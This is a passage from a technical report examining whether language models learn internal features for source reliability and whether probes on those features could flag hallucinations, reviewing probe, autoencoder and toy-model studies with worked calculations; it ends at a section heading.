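# Internal Representations of Unreliable Sources in Language Models and Their Use in Detecting Hallucinations

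## The hypothesis and the concepts behind it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which will continue any document it is given. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Both kinds of model hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or that have no support in the training data or the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular chatbots, when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

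The writing that goes into pretraining varies a great deal in quality. Encyclopedias and court records sit next to conspiracy sites, spam, novels and plain mistakes. Predicting such a mixture well may require a model to pick up on which sort of document it is continuing, because a sentence about vaccines goes on differently on a health agency's page than on a site that sells miracle cures. If a model carries an internal signal of this kind, and if the signal also appears when the model makes something up, then developers could read the signal and warn the user. That is the hypothesis, and it contains two separate claims:

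1. Pretraining on unreliable text gives a model a reliability feature. Unreliable text here means text from a source whose statements are often false or invented, whether or not a given sentence is false. A reliability feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks how reliable the text, or its apparent author, is.
2. This feature is active, and registers "unreliable", when the model itself fabricates: when it invents, say, a citation to an article that nobody wrote.

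The question grew out of two early findings about truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, answered yes-no questions using only a model's internal activity, without labelled examples. Their method got 71.2% right on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on the same kind of internal data and sorted true from false sentences with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model.

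Neither study varied the source of the text, so neither tests the first claim. Proving the first claim would not settle the second. A model could distinguish tabloids from textbooks almost perfectly while processing them and still show nothing unusual while inventing a textbook passage, because the invented passage has a textbook's vocabulary and tone.

There is still some reason to expect a link between hallucinations and the representation of unreliable sources. Each word a model generates joins its input, and the network processes it like any other. Burns and colleagues remark that a model trained to imitate text should be more likely to predict false text after other false text. If a model registers its own fabricated sentence as false, that sentence should therefore push it towards the state that an unreliable document produces. It is doubtful, however, that the model does register the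 sentence as false. *Why do LLMs hallucinate*, a forum post, argues that a base model's hallucinations are just incorrect predictions, and that the mechanism for checking whether a fact is knowable is not necessarily active by default. In the post's example, the Llama 3 base model names Sergei Ivanov as president of Russia in 2080, but the same model can answer that it does not know when the prompt presents the text as the output of a system that does not hallucinate.

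### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The Earth orbits the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 to "Sun" and much less to each of the others. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training document. It does this whether or not the document is true, so training on "The sun orbits the Earth" raises the probability of "Earth" after "The sun orbits the".

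A language model generates text by picking a token, appending it to the input and predicting the next one. It cannot take a token back, and Azaria and Mitchell point out that this alone can lead it to state something false. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. A detector would have nothing to flag in those four words, but the March 2023 version of GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false.

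Between input and output, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied have 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The layers pass information along in a running list called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. This description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. When a model is given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", according to Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, early layers add attributes of Obama at the position of his name, middle layers carry them to the last word of the prompt, and upper layers extract "Honolulu".

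Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that moving along a direction means more of the concept. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the linear probe as the simplest tool that follows from this assumption. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

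p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, the probe learns w and b from labelled examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with two activations h = (2, −1), weights w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1 and the probability is about 0.73.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how a probe's estimate can differ from a model's answer. Asked whether Sting is a police officer, a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a probe on its activations puts the chance that "yes" is correct at 0.1. In the two models studied, most such disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure. Confident contradictions, which most resemble lying, were rare on two of the three datasets. Liu and colleagues also caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe has found.

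Another problem is that a probe learns whatever separates its examples. If all the true sentences come from Wikipedia and all the false ones from a forum, the probe may learn to tell Wikipedia from the forum. The usual check is to test whether the probe transfers to a kind of text, a topic or a model that was not used in its training. Azaria and Mitchell, for instance, trained on five topics and tested on a sixth.

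Burns and colleagues searched, without using labels, for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. They added a second condition to stop the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Properties other than truth can satisfy both conditions, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) relays the objection that the most prominent direction left after the method's corrections need not represent knowledge.

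Researchers often grade a detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two fabrications scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two accurate statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The fabrication scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a fabrication and an accurate statement, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

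The AUC depends heavily on which wrong answers are used as positive cases. On a LLaMA model, Cheang and colleagues measured AUCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 for wrong answers with no strong association to their subject, such as giving Portland as the birthplace of a "Brenda Johnston" about whom the model has no information. For wrong answers that rest on a strong association, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", the AUCs were 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

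A probe looks for a property that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder starts without one. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a learned direction, b is a constant, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given token. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and a large number of active features. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a feature is active and try to work out what it represents. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one feature that is active on "LeBron James" and another on "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist. The method is good for discovering features, but *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which these features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines as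 detectors.

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs. The researcher adds a multiple α of a direction d to the activation h, replacing h with h + αd. If h is (2, −1), d is (1, 0) and α is 3, the network continues from (5, −1). Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, which a probe cannot do because it only reads activations. The Gemma 2 model that Ferrando and colleagues tested declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown without steering, but made up an answer when they added the direction for known entities. Similarly, if a reliability feature plays a part in fabrication, pushing it up or down should change how often the model fabricates.

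### Source, truth and familiarity

A probe that flags hallucinations might be detecting the reliability of the source, as the hypothesis requires. It might instead be detecting a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones regardless of source, or a familiarity feature, which tracks whether the model has stored knowledge of the entity under discussion. These three usually coincide in ordinary text, because reliable sources mostly make true statements, often about well-documented people, but a short made-up biography can separate them.

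The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and studied physics in Paris" is true even when it appears in a biography on a conspiracy site. An encyclopedia could print a false version, with Vienna in place of Warsaw. A third version keeps the encyclopedia's layout and the original wording but changes the name to Ottilie Varnbeck, a physicist invented for this example.

| Version of the biography | Apparent source | Statement | Person |
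|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, born in Warsaw, on a conspiracy site | unreliable | true | familiar |
| Curie, born in Vienna, in an encyclopedia | reliable | false | familiar |
| Varnbeck, born in Warsaw, in an encyclopedia's style | reliable | false | unfamiliar |

The Varnbeck entry is typical of fabrications. A reliability feature that responded only to style would register the entry as reliable, and the second claim would fail. For the claim to hold, the feature would have to respond to something less superficial, perhaps to confident detail about an untraceable person, which is more common in the work of people who make things up. A truth direction would not obviously help, because the model has nothing to check Varnbeck's birthplace against. A familiarity feature would easily catch the entry, but it would also flag an accurate entry on an obscure real physicist.

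So a probe could reach a high AUC on cases like Varnbeck's by detecting only familiarity, and the result would support neither claim. To support the second claim, an experiment has to rule this out, for instance by comparing true and fabricated statements about equally obscure people.

### Imitated falsehoods and fabrications

False statements also differ in where the model got them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions to elicit imitated falsehoods, which are false statements that a model repeats because its training data contains them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally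 did worse than smaller ones of the same family. Those scores are out of date, but the explanation Lin and colleagues favoured is still useful. They suggested that a model that fits its training data better also reproduces the falsehoods in it better. They contrasted these imitated falsehoods with errors that occur because the model has not learned a task well enough, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123.

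Fabrications are errors that a model does not copy from its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would produce errors even if its training data contained none. Their standard example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model cannot work out a date it has never seen, but fitting the distribution of text leads it to supply one anyway. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate of a well-calibrated base model should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This reasoning builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The paper discusses errors copied from training data separately, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out".

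This result limits the hypothesis. There would be no evident reason for a model trained only on reliable text to form a reliability feature, but it would still invent birthdays, so fabrication does not depend on the feature. The second claim must therefore be the weaker one that the feature and fabrication come to occur together in models trained on real text, which is of mixed reliability.

The border between the categories is not sharp. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" may appear in the training data, or the model may have assembled it from many accurate sentences that mention Obama and Chicago together. Published taxonomies also do not always draw the same line. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates statements that contradict known facts, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, from "factual fabrications" that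 nobody can verify, such as a trip to Mars by one Sarah Collins. This distinction is based on how a statement relates to the facts, not on whether the model copied or invented it.

Whether a model repeats a falsehood from its training data or fabricates one matters a good deal for the report's hypothesis. One account of how a model might acquire a reliability feature is the persona hypothesis, which holds that models group sources with common traits into truthful and untruthful "personas". Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, but they restrict it to untruthful text "supported by the pretraining data" and explicitly exclude hallucinations that models fabricate. Extending the idea to fabrications needs a separate argument, because a model repeating a conspiracy theory can take on the persona of authors in its training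 data, but no one in that data wrote about Ottilie Varnbeck.

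## Why predicting mixed text rewards tracking reliability

The argument for the first claim, that pretraining on unreliable text gives a model a reliability feature, starts from the training objective. Pretraining rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the next token, and documents generally aren't labeled as reliable or unreliable. A model should therefore learn a reliability feature only if it helps predict the rest of a document.

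### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. Some believe a set of propositions A, others believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is unsigned and has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes. Most articles are therefore internally consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

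A model that predicts these articles well has to infer the type of author from the opening. Suppose A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and authors pick propositions at random. An article that opens with a proposition from A cannot come from a B-author. It is twice as likely to come from an A-author as from someone who believes everything, because that person would have picked from B half the time. Each further proposition from A doubles the odds, so after five in total the odds are 32 to 1, and the model should give very little probability to anything from B. Andreas trained a small network on such articles, and a linear probe recovered the type of author from its activations with 98% accuracy.

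Ordinary prose creates the same pressure. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who believes this would believe, even though the belief is false and presumably rare in the training data.

An earlier model learned a property of authors without labels. In a 2017 experiment described by Andreas, Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The value of a single unit nonetheless predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the reviews that the network wrote. Sentiment is an easy case, though, because it affects the wording throughout a review, whereas the reliability of a document may matter for only a few words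 in each paragraph.

This argument doesn't require a model to represent reliability itself. A model of the encyclopedia must distinguish A-authors from B-authors, but it can do that without marking either group as right. A model of the web could likewise learn separate profiles for health agencies, tabloids and flat-Earth sites. Andreas's formal account also gives each author beliefs and desires, and either can make text unreliable. Someone who sincerely believes in a miracle cure will write rather different pages from a seller who knows it doesn't work, and a model might not group the two together.

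Under the persona hypothesis, tracking reliability might help a model predict mixed text. Joshi and colleagues assume that no source in the training data is truthful about everything. A health agency may be accurate about vaccines and never mention the moon landing. To have a notion of truth that extends across subjects, a model must connect sources that are truthful in different areas, which it can do if those sources have something in common. In the formal version, a persona generates sources and each source generates text, so sources with the same persona resemble one another. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, write in a similar style and agree that COVID vaccines are safe. A model that has learned this resemblance can use an unfamiliar source's treatment of one topic to predict its treatment of another.

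The hypothesis requires truthful sources to have features in common. Otherwise, a model could not form a general representation of truthfulness, however many true statements it was trained on. Joshi and colleagues tested this with small models trained on arithmetic. They also found that a probe given only a question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether a trained model would answer it truthfully.

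However, the common features may be superficial. Careful spelling, references and a formal tone often go with accuracy on the web, and a model that tracked only these could get much of the predictive benefit. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show some such features exist but don't identify them. They also mention that fact-checking sites could supply the connection directly by labelling a small number of claims as true or false.

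### What the first claim reveals about the second

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give an argument that doesn't depend on stylistic cues. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that in natural text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that can recognise "the moon landing was a hoax" as false can then assign a higher probability to the same author calling the Earth flat.

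The analysis of this benefit uses very simple documents. Each document makes two claims, and each claim gives an attribute of a subject, such as the capital of France or Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ the document is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are drawn at random from the list of possible answers. True and false documents are otherwise alike. "True" here means the answer that the training data usually gives for a subject, so a misconception that most documents repeat would count as true.

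The training loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An answer that the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and one that it gave 1/4 has a loss of two. We assume that the model has memorised all the correct answers and that the number of possible answers, N, is large.

If the model ignores the first claim, its best prediction for the second gives the correct answer a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all N answers. Its loss is then −log₂ ρ bits in a true document and log₂ N − log₂(1 − ρ) bits in a false one.

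If the model checks the first claim, it knows which kind of document it is reading, because with many possible answers a random one is almost never right. It pays nothing for the second answer in a true document. In a false document it pays log₂ N bits, which nobody can avoid because the answer is random. Knowing this one "truth bit" therefore saves −log₂ ρ bits in each true document and −log₂(1 − ρ) bits in each false one. The average saving is

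H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is the entropy of the truth bit.

| Share of true documents (ρ) | Saving in a true document | Saving in a false document | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

The saving from tracking reliability depends heavily on the number of possible answers. When ρ = 0.5, it is 0.99 bits with 512 possible answers, as in the main experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, but at most 0.31 bits for a yes-no question, because a random answer is then right half the time.

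Under the formula, more unreliable text strengthens the incentive to track reliability, up to the point where half the documents are false. Filtering unreliable documents out of the training data would therefore weaken the incentive. Ravfogel and colleagues found a broadly consistent pattern in the small models they trained. A truth direction appeared later when ρ was higher, and none appeared at ρ = 1 when the whole model was trainable.

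Real falsehoods are not random draws, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. People who think the moon landing was a hoax mostly repeat the same few arguments. If every subject had one standard false answer, the reduction in loss would still be H₂(ρ), because a model that used the first claim would not have to split its probability between two answers. But the bit would then separate two sets of beliefs, and the loss would not indicate which set was true.

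In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and all possible errors. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and smaller models did no better. With one false rule of a different design, the figure was 55.6%, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain. The experiment did not vary the source of the text or look for a reliability feature, but it suggests that models can tell truth from scattered errors more easily than from a consistent set of false claims, which conspiracy theories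 more closely resemble.

The incentive also does not determine which feature a model will learn. Statements that sound true usually are true, so a model that tracked plausibility would also reduce its loss. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate truth from plausibility in models saved at many points during pretraining. Their prompts contained labelled examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and common misconceptions. A model that relies on what sounds true will get these wrong. Performance repeatedly rose and fell during pretraining, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for a model's limited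 capacity. They measured answers rather than activations, so a truth direction may have persisted while the model failed to use it. But their result is a reason to doubt that the training objective reliably produces a representation of truth.

### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

Tracking reliability helps a model predict text only if false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the corpus from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators labelled events by whether they happened. They kept only the event mentions with a definite label, which left 71,274 mentions in 2,913 articles. Of these mentions, 2.09% were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.044% expected by chance. The variance between articles in the share of certain-false mentions was also 23% greater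 than expected by chance.

Doubling a rare coincidence does not help prediction very much. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between two mentions, which is the number of bits that knowing one label saves in predicting the other. If both mentions have the overall rate of 2.09%, then both are certain-false in 0.09% of pairs, exactly one is in 4.00%, and neither is in 95.91%. The mutual information is

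0.0009 log₂(0.0009 / 0.00044) + 0.0400 log₂(0.0200 / 0.0205) + 0.9591 log₂(0.9591 / 0.9586)

or about 0.0003 bits when worked with unrounded chance rates (the report's own calculation, not one that Ravfogel and colleagues make). In the toy documents the two claims always share a truth value, so the mutual information is the full H₂(ρ). With the same 2.09% of false documents that would be 0.15 bits, roughly 500 times as much.

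The comparison slightly understates the case for the hypothesis, because a model can use everything earlier in the article, not just one mention. But each article contains about 24 labelled mentions, and even if the information from all of them added up, the total would be less than 0.01 bits. A saving that small might still influence a model over trillions of training tokens, although it would have to compete with many patterns that save more.

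A more basic problem with the test is that a claim can be true even when its event is labeled "certain-false". Li and colleagues define the label as marking an event that is "certain not to happen or have happened", which annotators judged from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver brakes and reverses the engine but is unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets the label because the driver did not stop, though the sentence may be accurate. Words such as "prevent" and "can not" are typical cues for the label, so Ravfogel and colleagues measured something closer to the clustering of negation, which would be common in an accurate account of a failed coup.

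The annotation procedure may also have produced some of the clustering. If an event did not happen, annotators were supposed to give the same label to the events that the text presents as its preconditions. A single negated event could therefore add several certain-false labels to an article.

The choice of corpus is a further problem. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but they are the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled them for *MAVEN*. About a third concern military conflicts and a tenth hurricanes. The hypothesis is about differences between sources, but all the texts come from one encyclopedia with one set of editorial rules. The corpus contains no unreliable sources, so it could hardly have shown that such sources make many false claims.

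So the MAVEN-Fact figures neither support the premise nor count against it, and 0.0003 bits is not an estimate of how strongly falsehoods cluster. A better test would take documents from sources of very different quality, check their claims against outside evidence, and count how often false claims appear together. False claims very likely do cluster on the open web, since some sites exist mainly to promote miracle cures.

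Some indirect evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, which Ravfogel and colleagues gave simple factual sentences to complete. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A model that had learned from text in which falsehoods cluster should behave this way, but so would a model that was only continuing the pattern of wrong answers in its prompt, so the result is inconclusive.

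### What the theory predicts for fabrications

All of this concerns text that a model reads, so it is relevant only to the first claim. The argument for the second claim starts with Andreas's observation that a human author has beliefs before starting to write, while a model starts generating text without being committed to any particular author. Each token the model samples adds information about who the author might be. If it happens to sample "sentient" after "rutabagas are", it should continue as someone who believes that would.

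By the same logic, a fabricated sentence should shift the reliability feature towards "unreliable" and make further falsehoods more likely, if the model represents the sentence as false. The loss does not label the sentence as an error, because pretraining loss compares the model's predictions with existing documents, and the model computes no loss when it later generates text for a user.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on what the model already knows. After reading a claim, an ideal predictor would update its odds that the author is reliable as follows:

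new odds = old odds × P(claim | reliable author) / P(claim | unreliable author)

A reliable author would almost never write "The capital of France is Rome", while an author who picks answers at random sometimes would. The ratio of the first probability to the second is close to zero, so the odds that the author is reliable fall sharply. The claim "Ottilie Varnbeck was born on 3 March" is about an invented physicist. A model without any information about Varnbeck has to treat all dates as about equally likely, so it would assign this date a probability of about 1/365 whether the author was a reliable biographer or was making the date up. The ratio is 1, and the odds do not change. An ideal predictor would not lower the odds merely because it could not check a date, since its training text contains many correct birthdays of people about whom it has no other information.

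The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues propose leads to a similar conclusion. In their toy model, the truth signal comes from comparing the answer the model has stored for a subject with the answer in the text. If the model has stored a wrong answer and writes it, the two match and the signal indicates "true". If the model has stored the right answer but happens to sample a different one, the mismatch should be detectable. A detector built on this mechanism would catch such sampling errors, but not inventions like Varnbeck's birthday, for which the model has no stored answer.

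Training a model as an assistant may make detection even harder. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Developers presumably aim for a character who is knowledgeable and honest. If they succeed, the model starts by assigning a high probability to the author being reliable, and an invented birthday gives it no reason to lower that probability.

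Fabrication could still be linked to the reliability feature if authors who make things up are more likely to give confident details about untraceable people. Varnbeck's name alone would then slightly lower the odds that the source is reliable, even though the date attached to it carries no information. The theory does not establish how common such text is, or whether the effect would be strong enough to outweigh an encyclopedic style.

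## Small models trained on known mixtures of true and false text

The theory describes an ideal predictor. Testing whether a real network behaves the same way is difficult with a model trained on web text, because nobody knows exactly which falsehoods its training data contains or who wrote them. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the training data themselves and training a small network on it. They then know which statements are false and what clues to reliability the text contains, so there are few possible explanations for anything a probe finds in the activations.

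The three experiments of this kind are relevant to the first claim, that training on unreliable text produces a reliability feature. The researchers probed the networks only on text written for the experiments, never while the networks were hallucinating.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas built the encyclopedia described in the previous section. It had 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, divided about equally among authors who believe only A, only B, or both. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries everything it retains in a single list of numbers (512 in this case).

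When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% were consistent with a B-author, and 36% mixed the two sets. These proportions are close to those in the training data. If the network had learned only how common each proposition was, and the two sets were equally large and did not overlap, about one article in 500 would have contained propositions from only one set.

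The linear probe that recovered the type of author with 98% accuracy used the network's state at the fifth token. This is about the best accuracy any reader could achieve after five tokens. If each token is one proposition, an author who believes everything will draw the first five from the same set one time in sixteen, and so look like an A-author or a B-author. Authors who believe everything write a third of the articles, so even an ideal reader would misjudge one article in 48, for an accuracy of 97.9%.

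Andreas also tested whether the network uses this information. He averaged its states over A-articles and had it generate text starting from that average. The text was A-type 89% of the time, and the rest was consistent with an author who believes both sets.

The network here represents the author's identity, which is not yet reliability, since neither A nor B is the true set. Andreas compares the author who believes everything, including contradictions, to an unreliable source, and this is the closest match in the experiment. A feature that separated this author from the other two would track consistency. But a probe that sorts articles into three types would work equally well if the network had three unrelated author profiles and no such feature.

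### Arithmetic with truthful and untruthful agents

Joshi and colleagues designed data in which some sources are right and others wrong. Each line is an equation preceded by the name of the agent who wrote it, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 10". Every operator has two readings, one of which the researchers designated as true. In their probing experiment, each reading adds the two numbers and its own constant, and the researchers drew the constants at random for each operator. If the constants are 5 and 40, the true answer to "3 op 2" is 10 and the false one is 45. An agent who is truthful about an operator gives the true answer more than 80% of the time, and an untruthful agent gives it less than 20%.

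They trained small transformers, with four layers, on two versions of these data:

- With a truthful group: agents A and B are truthful about every operator, and C and D about none.
- Without a truthful group: each of the four agents is truthful about a different quarter of the operators.

Joshi and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations at the equals sign, whether the answer it was about to produce would be true. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. They measured its performance by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the cases it picks out that are correct) with recall (the share of the relevant cases it finds) and is 1 for a perfect probe. With 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators, the F1 score was higher when the data contained a truthful group. Without such a group, the score also varied widely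 between runs. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give their values, so the size of the gap can only be estimated from the graph.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model can separate true from false statements only if the truthful sources form a group. The probe supports this conclusion less strongly than it might seem to.

In the data with a truthful group, the agent's letter alone determines whether the agent is right, whatever the operator. A probe that only detected "A or B" in the activations would therefore pass the test on unseen operators, even if the model had four unrelated agent profiles. The same probe would fail on the data without a group. The two versions also differ in the proportion of true equations, which affects F1 scores. About half of the equations are true in the data with a group, where two of the four agents are right about each operator, compared with roughly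 30% in the data without one, where only one agent is right.

A second experiment is more convincing because it tests the model's answers. It has seven agents and four operators, and the true and false readings of each operator are now very different. For one operator, the true reading adds the first digit of x + 4 to the first digit of 2y, and the false reading adds the last digit of 2y to the first two digits of x. For x = 23 and y = 31, the answers are 8 and 25. Agents A and B are truthful about all four operators, and C about none. Agents D to G use only three of the operators in the training data. D is untruthful about all three, E and F are truthful about some of them, and G is truthful about all three.

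Joshi and colleagues then tested these agents on the fourth operator. The model used the true reading for G and the false one for D, with little variation between runs. In comparison data, where A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, the probability of the true answer was close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others. The model had never seen G use the fourth operator, so it must have connected G with A and B because they agreed on the other three.

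This is good evidence that a model can extend what it has learned about a source to a new subject, but not that it can identify which sources are right. The researchers call the reading that A and B share "true", but nothing in the data marks it as correct except that A and B share it. Flat-Earth sites that agreed with one another across many topics would form just as good a group. Joshi and colleagues also note that, unlike in real text, the agent's name is given explicitly, the two readings are about equally hard to compute, and truthful agents agree on everything.

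To study how the model produces its answers, they also trained two probes on its last layer, using the data with a truthful group. At the first digit where the true and false answers differ, one probe predicted the true answer's digit and the other predicted the false answer's. For agent D, who is mostly untruthful, the probe for the true answer was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a control probe that predicted the answer to an unrelated operation. For agent G, who is mostly truthful, the probe for the false answer was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 23.9% for its control. The model apparently computes both answers and then selects one to suit the agent.

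If large models do something similar, the right answer may be readable in the activations even while the model repeats a misconception. That would help detect imitated falsehoods, but not a fabricated birthday, because the model has no right answer stored.

### How a single layer can compute truth

Ravfogel and colleagues left out agent names and any other sign of the source. Each training sequence reduces a two-claim document from the previous section to four tokens, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", and is true with probability ρ. The model can predict whether the second attribute will be correct only by checking the first against memorised facts.

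To find out how a network does this, they simplified a transformer until they could interpret every weight. It has one layer, with attention fixed so that each position receives the average of what it and earlier positions contribute. Training adjusts only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes. Every token has its own input coordinate and a separate output coordinate that holds the score for predicting that token next. The last step is layer normalisation, which divides the activation vector by its length.

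Training gave W a regular structure. Writing in(·) and out(·) for a token's input and output coordinates, the contributions of France and Paris are

W·France = −α₁ in(France) + β₁ out(Paris)

W·Paris = α₂ in(France) − β₂ out(Paris)

where α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are all positive. A subject subtracts its own input coordinate and raises the score of its correct attribute. An attribute adds the input coordinate of the subject it belongs to and lowers its own score.

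If α₁ = α₂ = α and β₁ = β₂ = β, the contributions of France and Paris cancel exactly. For the false pair "France Rome", the second contribution is α in(Italy) − β out(Rome), so nothing cancels:

W·France + W·Rome = −α in(France) + α in(Italy) + β out(Paris) − β out(Rome)

The activation at the attribute's position contains half of this sum, because attention averages over two tokens. It also contains the attribute's own input coordinate and a coordinate marking the position, each equal to 1. The position coordinates make contributions through W as well, which are assumed to cancel here. With α = β = 1, the two pairs work out as follows:

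| Quantity | France, Paris | France, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of half the sum | 0 | 4 × (1/2)² = 1 |
| Squared length of the whole activation | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Position coordinate before normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Position coordinate after normalisation | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |

(The formula that Ravfogel and colleagues print for the false pair, 2 + 2α² + 2β², omits the averaging and would give 6 instead of 3. This affects the size of the gap but not its existence.)

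Normalisation turns the difference in length between the two cases into a difference along a direction. A probe can then separate them using the position coordinate alone, with a threshold of about 0.64.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at this position without normalisation, because each token adds a fixed amount to the activation. For example, the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" contain the same four tokens as the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so the activations of the true pairs add up to the same total as those of the false pairs. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation, so it cannot give both true pairs higher values than both false pairs.

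The network uses the difference at the second subject. After "France Paris Japan", normalisation divides by a smaller length, which makes the score for Tokyo larger and the prediction more confident. After "France Rome Japan", the leftover score for Paris equals the score for Tokyo, so the prediction is less certain. Adjusting confidence in this way lowers the loss because the second attribute in a false sequence is random.

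At the first attribute, the signal is a truth direction that encodes whether "France Paris" is true. At the second subject, it works as a simple reliability feature, because it affects how much the network uses its stored fact about Japan. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two descriptions because the claims in a sequence are always either both true or both random. Text from a real source that is usually reliable but sometimes wrong would distinguish them.

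The same equations predict how the circuit would respond to an unfamiliar subject, a case that Ravfogel and colleagues do not discuss. W starts at zero, and training never changes the contribution of a token that does not appear, so an invented country contributes nothing. If "Rome" follows it, half of Rome's contribution remains, and the squared length is 2 + 2 × (1/2)² = 2.5, halfway between the values for a true and a false pair. Any other attribute would give the same value. The squared length would therefore indicate that the subject was unusual, but it would not distinguish a correct statement about it from a fabricated one. The circuit would behave like a familiarity feature, which is not enough for the second claim of this report's hypothesis.

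### When the truth direction appears during training

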